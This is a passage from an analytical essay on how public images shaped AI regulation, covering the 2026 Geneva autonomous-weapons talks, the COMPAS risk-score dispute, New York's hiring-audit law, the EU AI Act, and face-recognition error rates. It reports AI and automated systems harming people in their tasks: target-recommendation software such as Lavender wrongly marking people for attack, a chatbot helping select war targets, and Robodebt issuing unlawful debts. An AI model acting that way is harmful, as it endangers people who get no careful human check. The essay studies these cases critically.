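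All parties accepted the report on 4 September and discussed it the following week, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States called the report a collective success. Russia welcomed it and repeated that it saw no convincing argument for any further restriction on these weapons.

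### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and continued into the next morning. In a video message, Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

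Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates continued in informal sessions. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the week. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 began with majority support. By Thursday evening, all its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark text still in dispute. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and it no longer specified that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

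The parties adopted that version, under which a group of experts will report back in 2028 on an instrument that may or may not be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called it a "watered-down mandate".

Russia did most of the visible blocking, and delegates told Løvold that the head of its delegation said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. But Russia was not the only obstacle, since the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The public record supports this most clearly for Turkey, which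 told the experts in September that their work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Japan and South Korea publicly asked for the talks to continue within the CCW, and Britain asked for a mandate with "broad support". These positions are all compatible with opposing a treaty.

The consensus rule gave these governments a veto, but the majority had a way around it. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) put the number needed at 65, so the 98 states could have had their conference if most of them had signed such a request. Panama raised the option in September. Others were wary of any process that the military powers might ignore, and South Korea stressed the need to bring "all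 major states" along. A treaty without the United States or Russia would leave out two of the countries that most want to build autonomous weapons.

### Taking the definition apart

The argument about what counts as an autonomous weapon was separate from the argument about a treaty. In September 2025, Robert in den Bosch issued new versions of the definition on two successive days and further thoughts on a third, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. His draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as weaponry combined with other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target". The system must be able to do all three "without intervention" from a human operator while it performs them.

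The December draft used "lethal" more broadly than ordinary English does. A system still counted if someone used it to injure people or damage objects, so the draft covered weapons that only blind people or only destroy equipment. It left out machines without weapons, such as a surveillance drone that films a village and sends the pictures to an analyst.

A weapon meets the definition only if it can identify, select and engage a target, because "and" joins the three verbs. Identifying a target means recognising an object as, say, a tank. Selecting it means choosing that tank for attack, and engaging it means attacking. Some attack drones in Ukraine fly the last stretch by themselves after a pilot has chosen the target, so that jamming cannot stop them. The definition does not cover these drones because they engage the target without selecting it.

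The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses only "select and engage". In den Bosch put "identify" back into the draft in December 2025. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants at an online consultation in January objected that the extra verb would narrow the definition. Presumably they worried that if officers programmed a weapon to look for a certain type of radar, their government could argue that people had identified the target and that the weapon was therefore not autonomous. In den Bosch had tried to meet the objection with a sentence saying that a weapon still meets the definition when a human sets the parameters of its targets, but the critics thought this inadequate.

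Replacing "and" with "or" would have a much larger effect. The table's examples include Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, and Lavender, Israeli software that reportedly lists people as possible targets.

| System | What the machine does by itself | Covered with "and"? | Covered with "or"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harpy loitering munition | Finds, chooses and attacks radars | Yes | Yes |
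| Phalanx in automatic mode | Detects, chooses and shoots at missiles | Yes | Yes |
| Heat-seeking missile fired by a pilot | Follows the aircraft the pilot chose | No | Yes |
| Lavender | Proposes people for officers to approve | No | Only if it forms one system with a weapon |

With "or", the definition would cover ordinary guided missiles, which armies have used for decades and which hardly anyone in Geneva wanted to restrict. It still might not cover Lavender, because the draft describes a "functionally integrated" combination that includes a weapon, and software in an office that sends a list to an air force may not qualify. A separate rule would be a better way to regulate such software than changing the conjunction to "or".

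The words "without intervention" are the clearest reason the draft excludes target-recommendation systems, software that proposes targets to people who then decide whether to attack. They also exclude remotely piloted drones, though journalists, including Deen, often count these as autonomous weapons. The draft set no minimum for what counts as intervening, so an officer who glances at a name and presses a button intervenes, as does one who studies the evidence for an hour. Sari (2026) quotes another version by the chair, which refers to intervention "by a human operating the system". That wording is slightly looser because it does not tie the intervention to identifying, selecting or engaging a target.

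The definition agreed in September depends on what a system "is capable of". In den Bosch explained in a session transcribed by the United Nations that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A maker therefore cannot take a gun with both supervised and unsupervised modes out of the definition by advertising it as a supervised system. In a working paper on the July draft, the ICRC (2026) had called the definition workable and urged states not to narrow it.

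The final text also includes a concession, treating a "specific group of targets" differently from a general category. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation that the attack's planners had identified themselves. A weapon sent against "any tank in this valley" is therefore covered, but one sent against a tank column that officers have already picked out apparently is not, even if it selects by itself which tank to hit first.

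### What counts as human control

In Geneva, Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" became "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and then just control and human judgement. Under the December draft, this would require commanders to limit a weapon's types of targets, where and for how long it could operate, and how many attacks it could make by itself. They would also have to be able to deactivate it in time. People would therefore exercise control mostly by setting limits before an attack, and would not have to approve each shot.

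Governments disagreed about how much even this required. Turkey stated for the record that the wording did not require constant direct control or create a new legal standard. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Panama regretted that the September report lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement. Stop Killer Robots feared that the discussion had focused so heavily on compliance with existing law that it played down the broader importance of meaningful control. The group also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft did not contain.

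A strict standard of human control could in principle apply to any attack, whether a machine or a person makes the final decision. The Geneva draft applied its standard only to weapons that met its definition of an autonomous weapon. Its request that states guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, was also limited to those weapons. Automation bias is at least as serious when a person has to approve a computer's suggestion.

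### Software that recommends targets

The best-known examples come from Gaza. In November 2023 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 described a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had said that people used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine had produced 100 in a day. In April 2024 the magazine reported on another system, Lavender, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers said the army knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases, which would be about 3,700 people if that rate held for the whole list.

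The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists and described its software as a tool for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their figures. But the two sides disagree about the quality of human review, which the Geneva definition does not cover. In both accounts a person approved the targets, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon under that definition.

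American forces have since used a general-purpose chatbot for similar work. The Washington Post reported that they used one from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That averages one target every minute and a half, but many teams can review targets at once, and the figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked them.

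In September, the American and Russian delegations deleted the provision on human review of targets identified by AI. It would have been the closest thing in the report to a rule on this problem. The report was about autonomous weapons, so the provision might have applied only to them. If so, it would have required a person to check targets that an autonomous weapon had found, but would not have covered Lavender or Claude.

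Anthropic drew much the same line in its dispute with the Pentagon. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without any human involvement. He said current models were too unreliable for such weapons, but that the weapons might one day be necessary for national defence. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and he listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the tasks Claude already performed for the military.

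The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons without human involvement and that a supplier could not dictate military policy. It then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the strikes on Iran began within days. The company resisted one military use of AI despite serious consequences, while its model was helping with another that may have affected more people. Amodei based the distinction on reliability and did not invoke killer robots. A model too unreliable to choose targets alone may also give bad advice, though a person could catch the error if there is time to check.

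### Air defences, police and nuclear weapons

Unlike Lavender, many air defences meet the definition. Phalanx can detect, choose and fire at a missile without waiting for its crew. The September text defines autonomous weapons by capability, so such systems count even when their crews normally supervise them. But the text does not forbid them, and most governments see little wrong with a machine that shoots at missiles over open sea. The December draft also left room to exclude "certain types of systems" later.

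Air defences can kill friendly forces even when people supervise them. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. One battery's computer misidentified the Tornado as a missile, and the crew had very little time to check the identification. No campaign has turned such accidents into a vivid image of danger, and rules for autonomous weapons would address them only if the rules covered supervised systems and crew training.

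The convention applies to armed conflict, including civil war, so it does not cover police and border forces in peacetime. Since a 2001 amendment, it has also expressly excluded riots and other internal disturbances. In September the delegates narrowed the applicable law in the text to humanitarian law. The earlier wording was broad enough to include human rights law, which limits the use of force by police. A border robot that fired at migrants would therefore fall outside the text, even if it matched the popular image of a killer robot.

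The image of killer robots did affect rules for police elsewhere. In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme situations. Protesters denounced "killer robots", and the board reversed its decision a week later. The image led officials to restrict machines that the Geneva definition of autonomous weapons would not have covered, because a human would have operated them throughout.

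Nuclear command is also outside the convention, which covers conventional weapons, but governments have addressed it elsewhere. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later the General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, though the United States and Russia voted against it. Computers that start nuclear wars have been a staple of films since the 1980s and are at least as vivid as killer robots, so lack of an image cannot explain why the Geneva talks left nuclear command out.

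### Did the image narrow the talks?

Target-recommendation systems easily meet the first part of the test, which is whether people knew of the harm. By 2026 diplomats had read about Lavender, and their draft mentioned automation bias. The systems only partly meet the second part, which requires a recorded proposal and refusal. Two delegations got a rule on human review deleted, but that rule may not have applied to target-recommendation systems, and nobody is on record as proposing that the definition include them.

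The evidence suggests that the states that refused did so for reasons other than the robot image. None of them argued that advice software was safe because it did not look like a robot. The United States said it wanted the text to state existing law accurately. Russia argued that the weapons could reduce harm in war, and Turkey defended its freedom to develop them. India complained of "stigmatization" of new technologies, which may refer to the campaign's language, but it used the point to argue for more discussion and fewer restrictions.

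State interests explain the refusals better than the image of killer robots does. Both governments that led the September cuts are developing autonomous weapons, and one had just used AI to find targets on a large scale. They also cut provisions on reliability and traceability for autonomous weapons, which a government distracted by killer robots would have had no reason to do.

Officials in other forums had seen the same films and headlines, yet they evidently could consider target recommendation when their mandate allowed it. In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the United States sponsored a political declaration that also covered decision-support software. At the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul, about 60 countries endorsed a blueprint that covered AI in military intelligence and decision-making as well as in weapons.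 A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, with a focus on areas "other than lethal autonomous weapons systems".

However, all of these commitments are voluntary. The subject now has a forum, but that forum cannot make binding rules for the armies concerned. Voluntary commitments are easier to accept, but enthusiasm for them has still faded. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 REAIM summit in Spain signed the final declaration, and that neither the United States nor China did.

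The campaign may still have influenced the outcome earlier, by helping to put autonomous weapons, rather than military AI in general, on the agenda in 2013. But military lawyers also found it useful to draw the line there, and they did not need a science-fiction image to do so. The Pentagon's first directive on autonomy in weapons, issued on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, separated weapons that select and engage targets by themselves from those that need an operator to choose the targets.

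The frame has affected supporters of a treaty more clearly. In an August 2026 briefing, Stop Killer Robots cited harm to civilians from military AI in Gaza and Iran as a reason to act quickly, then asked states to regulate autonomous weapons. On the reported facts, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered the software used in either case. The campaign listed a ban on anti-personnel systems among the subjects missing from the talks, but did not name target-recommendation software. States had not reached consensus even on autonomous weapons, so the campaign had a good tactical reason not to ask for more.

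## Racial bias in a court risk score, and the audit laws that followed

Unlike the killer robot, the racist algorithm became a public image through software already in use. By 2016 courts across much of the United States consulted computer scores that estimated how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. That May the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that one widely used score, COMPAS, was biased against black people. New York City later made employers test hiring software for racial and sex bias, and the European Union wrote rules on biased data into its AI Act. These rules address algorithmic bias, which occurs when a computer system gives systematically worse results for some social groups than for others. But a system can also harm people by being wrong about everyone, and comparing groups may not reveal that.

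### "Machine Bias"

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* began with two petty thefts in Florida. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old, had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and dropped both when a woman ran after them. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools. He had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 out of 10 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

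The article put their police photographs and scores side by side and used the same layout for other pairs. Readers could see the injustice without knowing any statistics. The story also fits Keck and Sikkink's account of issues that spread easily, since it concerned equal treatment under the law and identified a company as responsible.

That company, Northpointe, derived its scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. None were about race, though some were about jailed parents and friends who took drugs. Northpointe did not disclose the full calculation. In Wisconsin, Paul Zilly agreed to a plea deal of one year in county jail for stealing a lawnmower and tools. After seeing his scores, the judge rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months, and said he would probably have given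 that without COMPAS.

ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and followed 7,214 defendants for two years. Its analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, counted a new offence if it led to a jail booking and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The table gives the results for black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
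| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its charge of bias mainly on the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be rated higher risk, and white reoffenders were more likely than black ones to be rated low risk. The photographs could not have established this, because an editor could also have found pairs that suggested the opposite bias. The county's records contained 349 white defendants whom COMPAS had wrongly rated higher risk and 532 black reoffenders whom it had rated low risk.

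Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that in building its dataset, ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45 to 36 per cent but hardly changes the two error rates behind the charge of bias.

ProPublica's analysis also contained findings that never became part of the public image. Age predicted a high score better than race did. After ProPublica adjusted for criminal history, later offending, race and sex, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a high score. After a similar adjustment, black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white ones to get one. Among people rated high risk, 61 per cent of men reoffended but only 48 per cent of women, so the rating overstated women's risk relative to men's. Only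 20 per cent of the people COMPAS expected to commit a violent crime did so, which suggests the violence score was a poor guide for defendants of any race.

### How both sides could be right

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the charge of racial bias. The company said that ProPublica had ignored the different reoffending rates of black and white defendants, and that Northpointe's scores were equally accurate for both. Its argument relies on the last row of the table, which shows that a flagged defendant had roughly the same chance of reoffending whether black or white, so a judge had no reason to read the score differently for the two groups.

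Both sides had described the data correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that their two standards of fairness conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. Northpointe's standard, "predictive parity", requires that the same share of flagged people reoffend in each group. ProPublica's standard, "error rate balance", requires equal rates of false alarms and of missed reoffenders. The quantities are tied together by an equation:

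false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* is the share of reoffenders the score misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-reoffenders the score flags. If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different *p*, their false-alarm rates must differ.

Suppose there are two groups of 600 people each. Half of group A reoffend, and 30 per cent of group B do. In both groups, the score fails to flag 35 per cent of reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend.

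| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 195 | 117 |
| Everyone flagged | 325 | 195 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 130 | 78 |
| All non-reoffenders | 300 | 420 |
| False-alarm rate | 43% | 19% |

Group A has more false alarms because the score flags more of its members, and its false alarm rate is higher still because it has fewer non-reoffenders. A programmer could lower that rate to 19 per cent without missing more reoffenders, but only with better information about group A. Then 78 per cent of A's flagged members would reoffend, compared with 60 per cent of B's, so a flag would indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group.

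*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores on a continuous scale. Its three fairness conditions are that a given score means the same probability of reoffending in each group, that reoffenders in both groups get the same average score, and that non-reoffenders do too. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates. The result also applies to human estimates of risk, so replacing COMPAS with a person's judgment would not remove the conflict.

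The mathematics does not determine which standard is preferable. A judge deciding whom to release has reason to want a flag to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who would never reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of a false alarm. Chouldechova worked out the effect of giving flagged people longer sentences. In the example above, if a flag added a year, people in group A who would not have reoffended would serve about three months more on average than their counterparts in group B.

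The argument also depends on how people measure reoffending. ProPublica counted jail bookings, which reflect police decisions as well as crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the racial difference in measured reoffending results from discrimination. A score can then pass Northpointe's test by accurately predicting bookings that partly reflect that discrimination.

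### From the article to legislation

In July 2016, within two months of ProPublica's findings, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled on Eric Loomis's challenge to a judge's use of COMPAS in sentencing him. The court said judges could keep using the score as long as it did not decide the sentence. But its opinion, which cited ProPublica's analysis, required written warnings, including one that studies had questioned whether such scores disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk.

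The evidence is equally direct for a New York City bill that Council Member James Vacca introduced in August 2017. He told ProPublica that its investigation had inspired him, according to its article *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms*. ProPublica had an interest in reporting its own influence, but the statement came from the bill's sponsor. Vacca first wanted city agencies to publish the source code of algorithms they used for policing, penalties and services. After the mayor's officials raised privacy and security objections, the council settled for a task force to study the matter. Mayor Bill de Blasio signed the bill on 11 January 2018, according to Fordham IPLJ's *New York City’s Push for Accountable Algorithms* (2018).

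A story about race had moved the legislator to act, but his bill required the task force to look for discrimination by age, religion, gender, sexual orientation and citizenship status as well as race.

New York's better-known measure, Local Law 144, covers hiring and promotion. Council Member Laurie Cumbo sponsored it in early 2020, and the council passed it in November 2021. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) traces the law to the city's earlier, troubled attempts to make its own algorithms transparent. If so, ProPublica influenced it indirectly. Unlike Vacca, Cumbo does not seem to have credited the newsroom publicly.

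### A ratio for bias

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to screen people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. A bias audit is a test that compares a system's results across groups, and the city's rules specify the calculation:

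impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52 per cent) and 170 of 390 black applicants (44 per cent), which gives black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Auditors must calculate these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

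Small groups make the ratio unstable. In the city's example, 7 of the 17 Native American women pass the screen, for a ratio of 0.79. If one more passed, the ratio would be 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, which avoids some misleading numbers but also leaves some minorities without a ratio.

Unlike the measures used by both sides in the COMPAS dispute, the impact ratio does not measure whether the tool's choices were right. This is practical in hiring, since an employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. COMPAS would have done badly by this measure. If a low risk score counts as being selected, black defendants in Broward County had an impact ratio of 0.63.

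But a useless tool could do well. Software that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in any large sample. In another of the city's examples, a tool rates applicants for "culture fit", but the required calculations do not measure whether people with high ratings are good at the job. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a journalist who tested an interview app and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English after answering only in German. If the app made the same mistake with everyone, its impact ratios would also be close to 1.

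### What employers published

Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 New York employers for audits and notices, and the students found only 18 audits and 13 notices. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies solely on hiring software, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law, a result Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

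Employers had little reason to worry about enforcement. The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Auditors called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, and three-quarters of their calls never reached the responsible department. Among 32 companies, that department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17. The department agreed to carry out most of the auditors' recommendations. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a company that publishes a bad ratio may invite a discrimination suit that costs far more.

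The published audits also have problems. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116, which they believed were all those available by early November 2024. Just over half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If all these applicants belonged to whichever group was being checked, 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8, though the researchers thought that assumption unlikely. If they resembled the other applicants, the figure was still 28 per cent. Some auditors had tested tools on randomly generated scores, which cannot show how a tool treats real applicants.

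### Why age and disability are missing

Local Law 144 takes its categories from a form on which large American employers report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex to the federal government. The form does not cover age or disability, so the audits do not have to either. In 2023, federal regulators settled their first algorithmic hiring case, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants, a practice that an audit under the New York law could have missed.

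The bill Cumbo introduced in 2020 was broader. It would have required auditors to assess whether a tool complied with the city's human rights law, which protects older and disabled people, but the final version dropped that requirement. Gerchick and colleagues cite a study of public comments on the city's rules that traces the narrow definition of a covered tool and the focus on race and sex to industry lobbying.

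People knew of the problem and a draft had covered it, which meets the first two parts of the test for showing that an image kept a harm out of the rules. But nobody seems to have justified the change by saying that racial bias mattered more. Lobbying and a convenient federal form explain the omission better, especially since Vacca's bill had included age.

### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, including using only a profile or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. It allows "high-risk" uses under strict conditions, and its list of them covers hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and courts. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the act requires only disclosure, and it imposes no duties on most software. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models.

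Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which contains its main rules on biased data, requires developers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. EU discrimination law protects older and disabled people at work, so the act covers groups that New York's audits omit. The EU did not prescribe a ratio, as New York did, so companies and standards bodies must decide what to measure.

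The act also requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and allow for human oversight. Bias is therefore one of several harms the law covers, so a system that treated all groups equally badly could still break it.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The ban on some forms of crime prediction has applied since February 2025.

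The act does not mention ProPublica. In its February 2020 white paper on AI, which prepared the way for the act, the European Commission warned that software for predicting reoffending could show racial and gender bias, but it supported this with a study of juvenile justice in Catalonia. ProPublica had helped make such software a standard example of bias, so it may have had an influence here too, but the documents do not show that it did.

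### A wrong sum and a harsh rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an automated system can do great harm without singling out a race. From 2015, the government used annual tax records to look for people who had claimed too much welfare. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme often divided annual income evenly across the year.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden income while she was unemployed. The government expected people like her to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

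In 2021 a federal judge found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people under its Robodebt scheme. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". A comparison by race might have shown some disparity if one group had more irregular work, but equalising the error rates would only have spread the unlawful debts more evenly between groups. Checking a sample of debts against payslips would have been a better test.

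In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters for years. Officials used a self-learning model to help choose which applications to examine, and one of its risk indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory and unlawful.

But the model only picked out families for scrutiny. The ruin came largely from a rule that could make parents repay a whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, if they could not document a small part of their childcare costs. The country's highest administrative court upheld that rule until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. An audit by nationality could have exposed the model's bias, but if officials had then chosen families at random, the rule would have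 ruined other families instead.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so the act would probably cover a model like the Dutch one. It probably would not cover Robodebt's averaging, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. That gap has little to do with whether legislators were thinking about race.

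### Is bias too narrow a frame?

Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum made the best-known case against the focus on bias in a 2018 essay, *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. They agreed that bias was real and harmful, but objected that computer scientists had turned it into a technical puzzle, which drew attention away from its social causes and from whether a given system should be built. Fixing bias could even make matters worse. After researchers found that face recognition worked less well on darker-skinned women, a company could fix the problem by collecting more photos of their faces, which would also give it a better tool for watching them.

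In *Beyond Debiasing*, a 2021 report for the campaign network European Digital Rights, Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses applied a similar criticism to EU policy. They argued that focusing on correcting data and outputs turns political questions into design questions, which technology companies are best placed to answer. New York's law supports part of this argument, because a debate about who should get jobs, and how, ended in a ratio that a vendor can pay to have calculated.

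In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that people debating AI ethics often assume a system works and ask only whether it works fairly. Many systems fail at their basic task, some because the task is impossible and others because of poor engineering or misuse. Such failures get less attention. For example, far more people remember COMPAS's racial error rates than its 20 per cent success rate in predicting violence. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* suggests a more basic problem, which is that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed, and this could add years to a prison sentence.

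One can reply to these critics that American campaigners and officials concentrated on bias because existing civil-rights law covered it. No general American law requires a hiring test to work. But in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not use tests that disproportionately excluded black applicants unless the tests were related to the job. Applicants with evidence of a racial disparity could therefore force a company to show that its test measured something useful. In such cases, people can use evidence of bias to challenge a system that does not work, when they might otherwise have no way to do so.

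This reply is convincing for American employment law, though Local Law 144 makes little use of the opportunity because it stops at calculating the disparity. The reply is weaker elsewhere. Robodebt's victims, for example, had a law that addressed their problem directly. In November 2019 the Australian government conceded, in a case brought by one of them, Deanna Amato, that it could not lawfully base her debt on averaged income. She did not have to show that the scheme had treated any group worse than another.

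## Error rates in face recognition, and the bans that followed

Powles and Nissenbaum's warning that fixing bias can make a system more dangerous applies most directly to face recognition. This software scores how alike photographs of faces are. A border gate compares a traveller with a single passport photo, which is a one-to-one comparison. Police usually run a one-to-many search, which compares a suspect's picture with a database of perhaps millions of faces. From 2018, American campaigners against police use of the technology relied largely on evidence that it made more mistakes about women and people with dark skin. Several cities then banned their police from using it at all, which goes well beyond correcting mistakes.

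### "Gender Shades"

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) provided the best-known evidence, although it tested software for a different task, guessing from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Joy Buolamwini, of the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, of Microsoft Research, suspected that overall accuracy scores hid large differences between groups, because about 80 per cent of the people in one standard test collection and 86 per cent in another had lighter skin.

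Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table shows each product's error rate.

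| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

An error rate of 35 per cent is very poor, given that a coin toss would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. The South African portraits were of good quality and showed people of many skin types, yet Microsoft's system made mistakes only on darker-skinned women, so bad photographs do not explain the errors. Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so skin colour alone does not explain them either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the training data might have lacked certain facial shapes or styles of appearance.

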